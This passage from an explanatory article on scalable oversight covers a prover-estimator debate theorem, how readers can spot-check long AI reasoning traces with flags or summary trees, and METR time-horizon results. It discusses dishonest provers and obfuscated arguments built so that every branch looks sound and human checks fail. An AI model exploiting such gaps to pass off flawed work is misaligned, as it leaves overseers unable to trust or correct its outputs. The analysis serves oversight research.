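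3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge a piece directly.

In each round, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new probabilities or, in the last round, with the person's judgment. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of that error correctly, and loses if it named the wrong direction.

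Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages zero. The estimator has defended itself by being honestly uncertain.

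The main theorem covers much more complicated cases. Let *d* be the number of layers in the argument, and let *ρ* measure how sensitive its conclusions are to mistakes in the subclaims. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least

1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1)

on nearly all questions. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to

(share of questions it answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

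Here *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. If *ρ* is 4 and there are two layers, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, while one that is right half the time earns at most 1/128 plus *η*. Developers could therefore tell from the average reward whether training had worked.

The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, with *ρ* reasonably small.

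Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. But if an argument has 200 steps that must all hold, and exactly one is wrong and is equally likely to be any of them, *ρ* is 200. Each step has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, yet the conclusion certainly fails, and the method has no advantage over checking steps at random.

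The method rejects a true answer if every argument for it is unstable. Rejecting such answers is safe but may make the method useless for some questions, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs, which often depend on every line, could go to a proof-checking program instead, with debate used for conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

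Computation is also a problem. The estimator must have access to the prover's abilities, and the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. A trained model might need far less than the bound, but the theorem proves only that a good estimator exists, and training would still have to find it. The results hold on average across questions, so they don't certify any single answer, and the method doesn't correct for systematic mistakes by the human judge.

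The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors for its July 2026 revision. The paper includes no experiments with language models.

### Twenty readings for two hundred steps

Someone reading an ordinary trace has no estimator and limited time. Suppose a trace has 200 steps, one is wrong, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. A reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong one, and would have to check 180 for a 90% chance. If ten steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would reach at least one of them about 66% of the time. An argument that fails only when many steps are wrong is therefore much easier to check.

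A tool that flags suspicious steps can improve those odds. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong steps but also 20% of sound ones. It will flag about 40 steps, and the reader has time to check half of them.

Alternatively, a summary tree could divide the 200-step trace into ten sections, each with four subsections of five steps. The reader would read 19 items: the ten section summaries, the four subsection summaries in one section, and the five steps in one subsection. If the summaries lead the reader to the right branch 80% of the time at each level, the reader finds the faulty step 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the summaries don't help locate the fault, the reader checks only five of the 200 steps and does worse than by ignoring the tree.

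| How the reader spends about 20 readings | Chance of reaching the wrong step | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at random | 10% | That the trace is complete |
| Flagged steps at random | About 40% | That the tool recognises this kind of mistake |
| Tree with informative summaries | 64% | That summaries reveal problems in the steps below them |
| Tree with uninformative summaries | 2.5% | The same, but wrongly |

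Flags and summaries reduce how much a person has to read, but the person must then trust whatever wrote them. If the same model wrote the trace and its summaries, a mistake it didn't detect in a step will probably be left out of the summary too. An obfuscated argument is the worst case for a tree, because every branch looks equally sound. All these figures also hold only if readers recognise the mistake when they reach it, and people often don't.

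Random checks are more useful to a developer than to a user who has only one answer to check. Suppose every run contains one wrong step, and checking 20 steps of a run has a 10% chance of finding it. A developer who checks 22 runs this way will find at least one mistake about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²²). The developer learns that the system is unreliable, but most of the users of those 22 answers still don't know where theirs went wrong.

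### When the work takes days

Models can now do pieces of work much longer than 15 minutes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

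Suppose a model completes a task that would take a skilled person 24 hours, or three working days. If that work were cut into 15-minute pieces, a person who spent two minutes checking each of the 96 pieces would need 3.2 hours. METR's earlier results showed the length of task that models can complete doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the task would be eight times as long after another year, and checking it would take nearly 26 hours. The two minutes are a guess, and a model's steps may not match a person's, but people's reading speed won't keep pace with that growth.

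Nobody has to read all this if a test can check the result, as with some of METR's tasks. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to read something to check work like this, and models are also less reliable at it.

METR's time horizons also depend on someone having prepared the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee. Models can therefore handle a very large piece of work once somebody has separated it from the rest and specified it well. The results show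 much less about whether models can divide up the work themselves, which was Wentworth's concern.

### Which tasks divide well

A task divides well when each piece needs little information from the others and someone can say in advance what a good result for that piece would be. Checking the pieces is easier when each has its own test, or when a few mistakes don't change the conclusion.

| Task | Doing it in small pieces | Checking it in small pieces |
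|---|---|---|
| Screening papers against fixed criteria | Works well, because each paper is separate | Works for the listed papers, but not for missing ones |
| Writing a fast test for prime numbers | Works well, because the job is self-contained | Works well, because known primes provide tests |
| Proving a theorem | Often hard, because the main idea may shape every part | Works well in a formal language, where a program checks each line |
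| Finding a bug in a long program | Hard, because the cause may be far from the symptom | Easy if a test that failed now passes |
| Judging the tone of a film review | Hard, because the effect is spread over paragraphs | Hard for the same reason |
| Designing a device whose parts constrain each other | Hard, because a fix may belong in another part | Partly possible, by testing the finished device |

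In many tasks, some parts are easier to separate and check than others. For the man asking about iron supplements, whether each trial was randomised is a separate question that the paper can answer. One misread trial also shouldn't reverse a pooled result from many good trials. Whether trials in younger people apply to him is harder to separate, because the answer may depend on his diet, his medicines and why he is tired. A model given only the trial report doesn't have that information, and he may not know which of those facts to mention.
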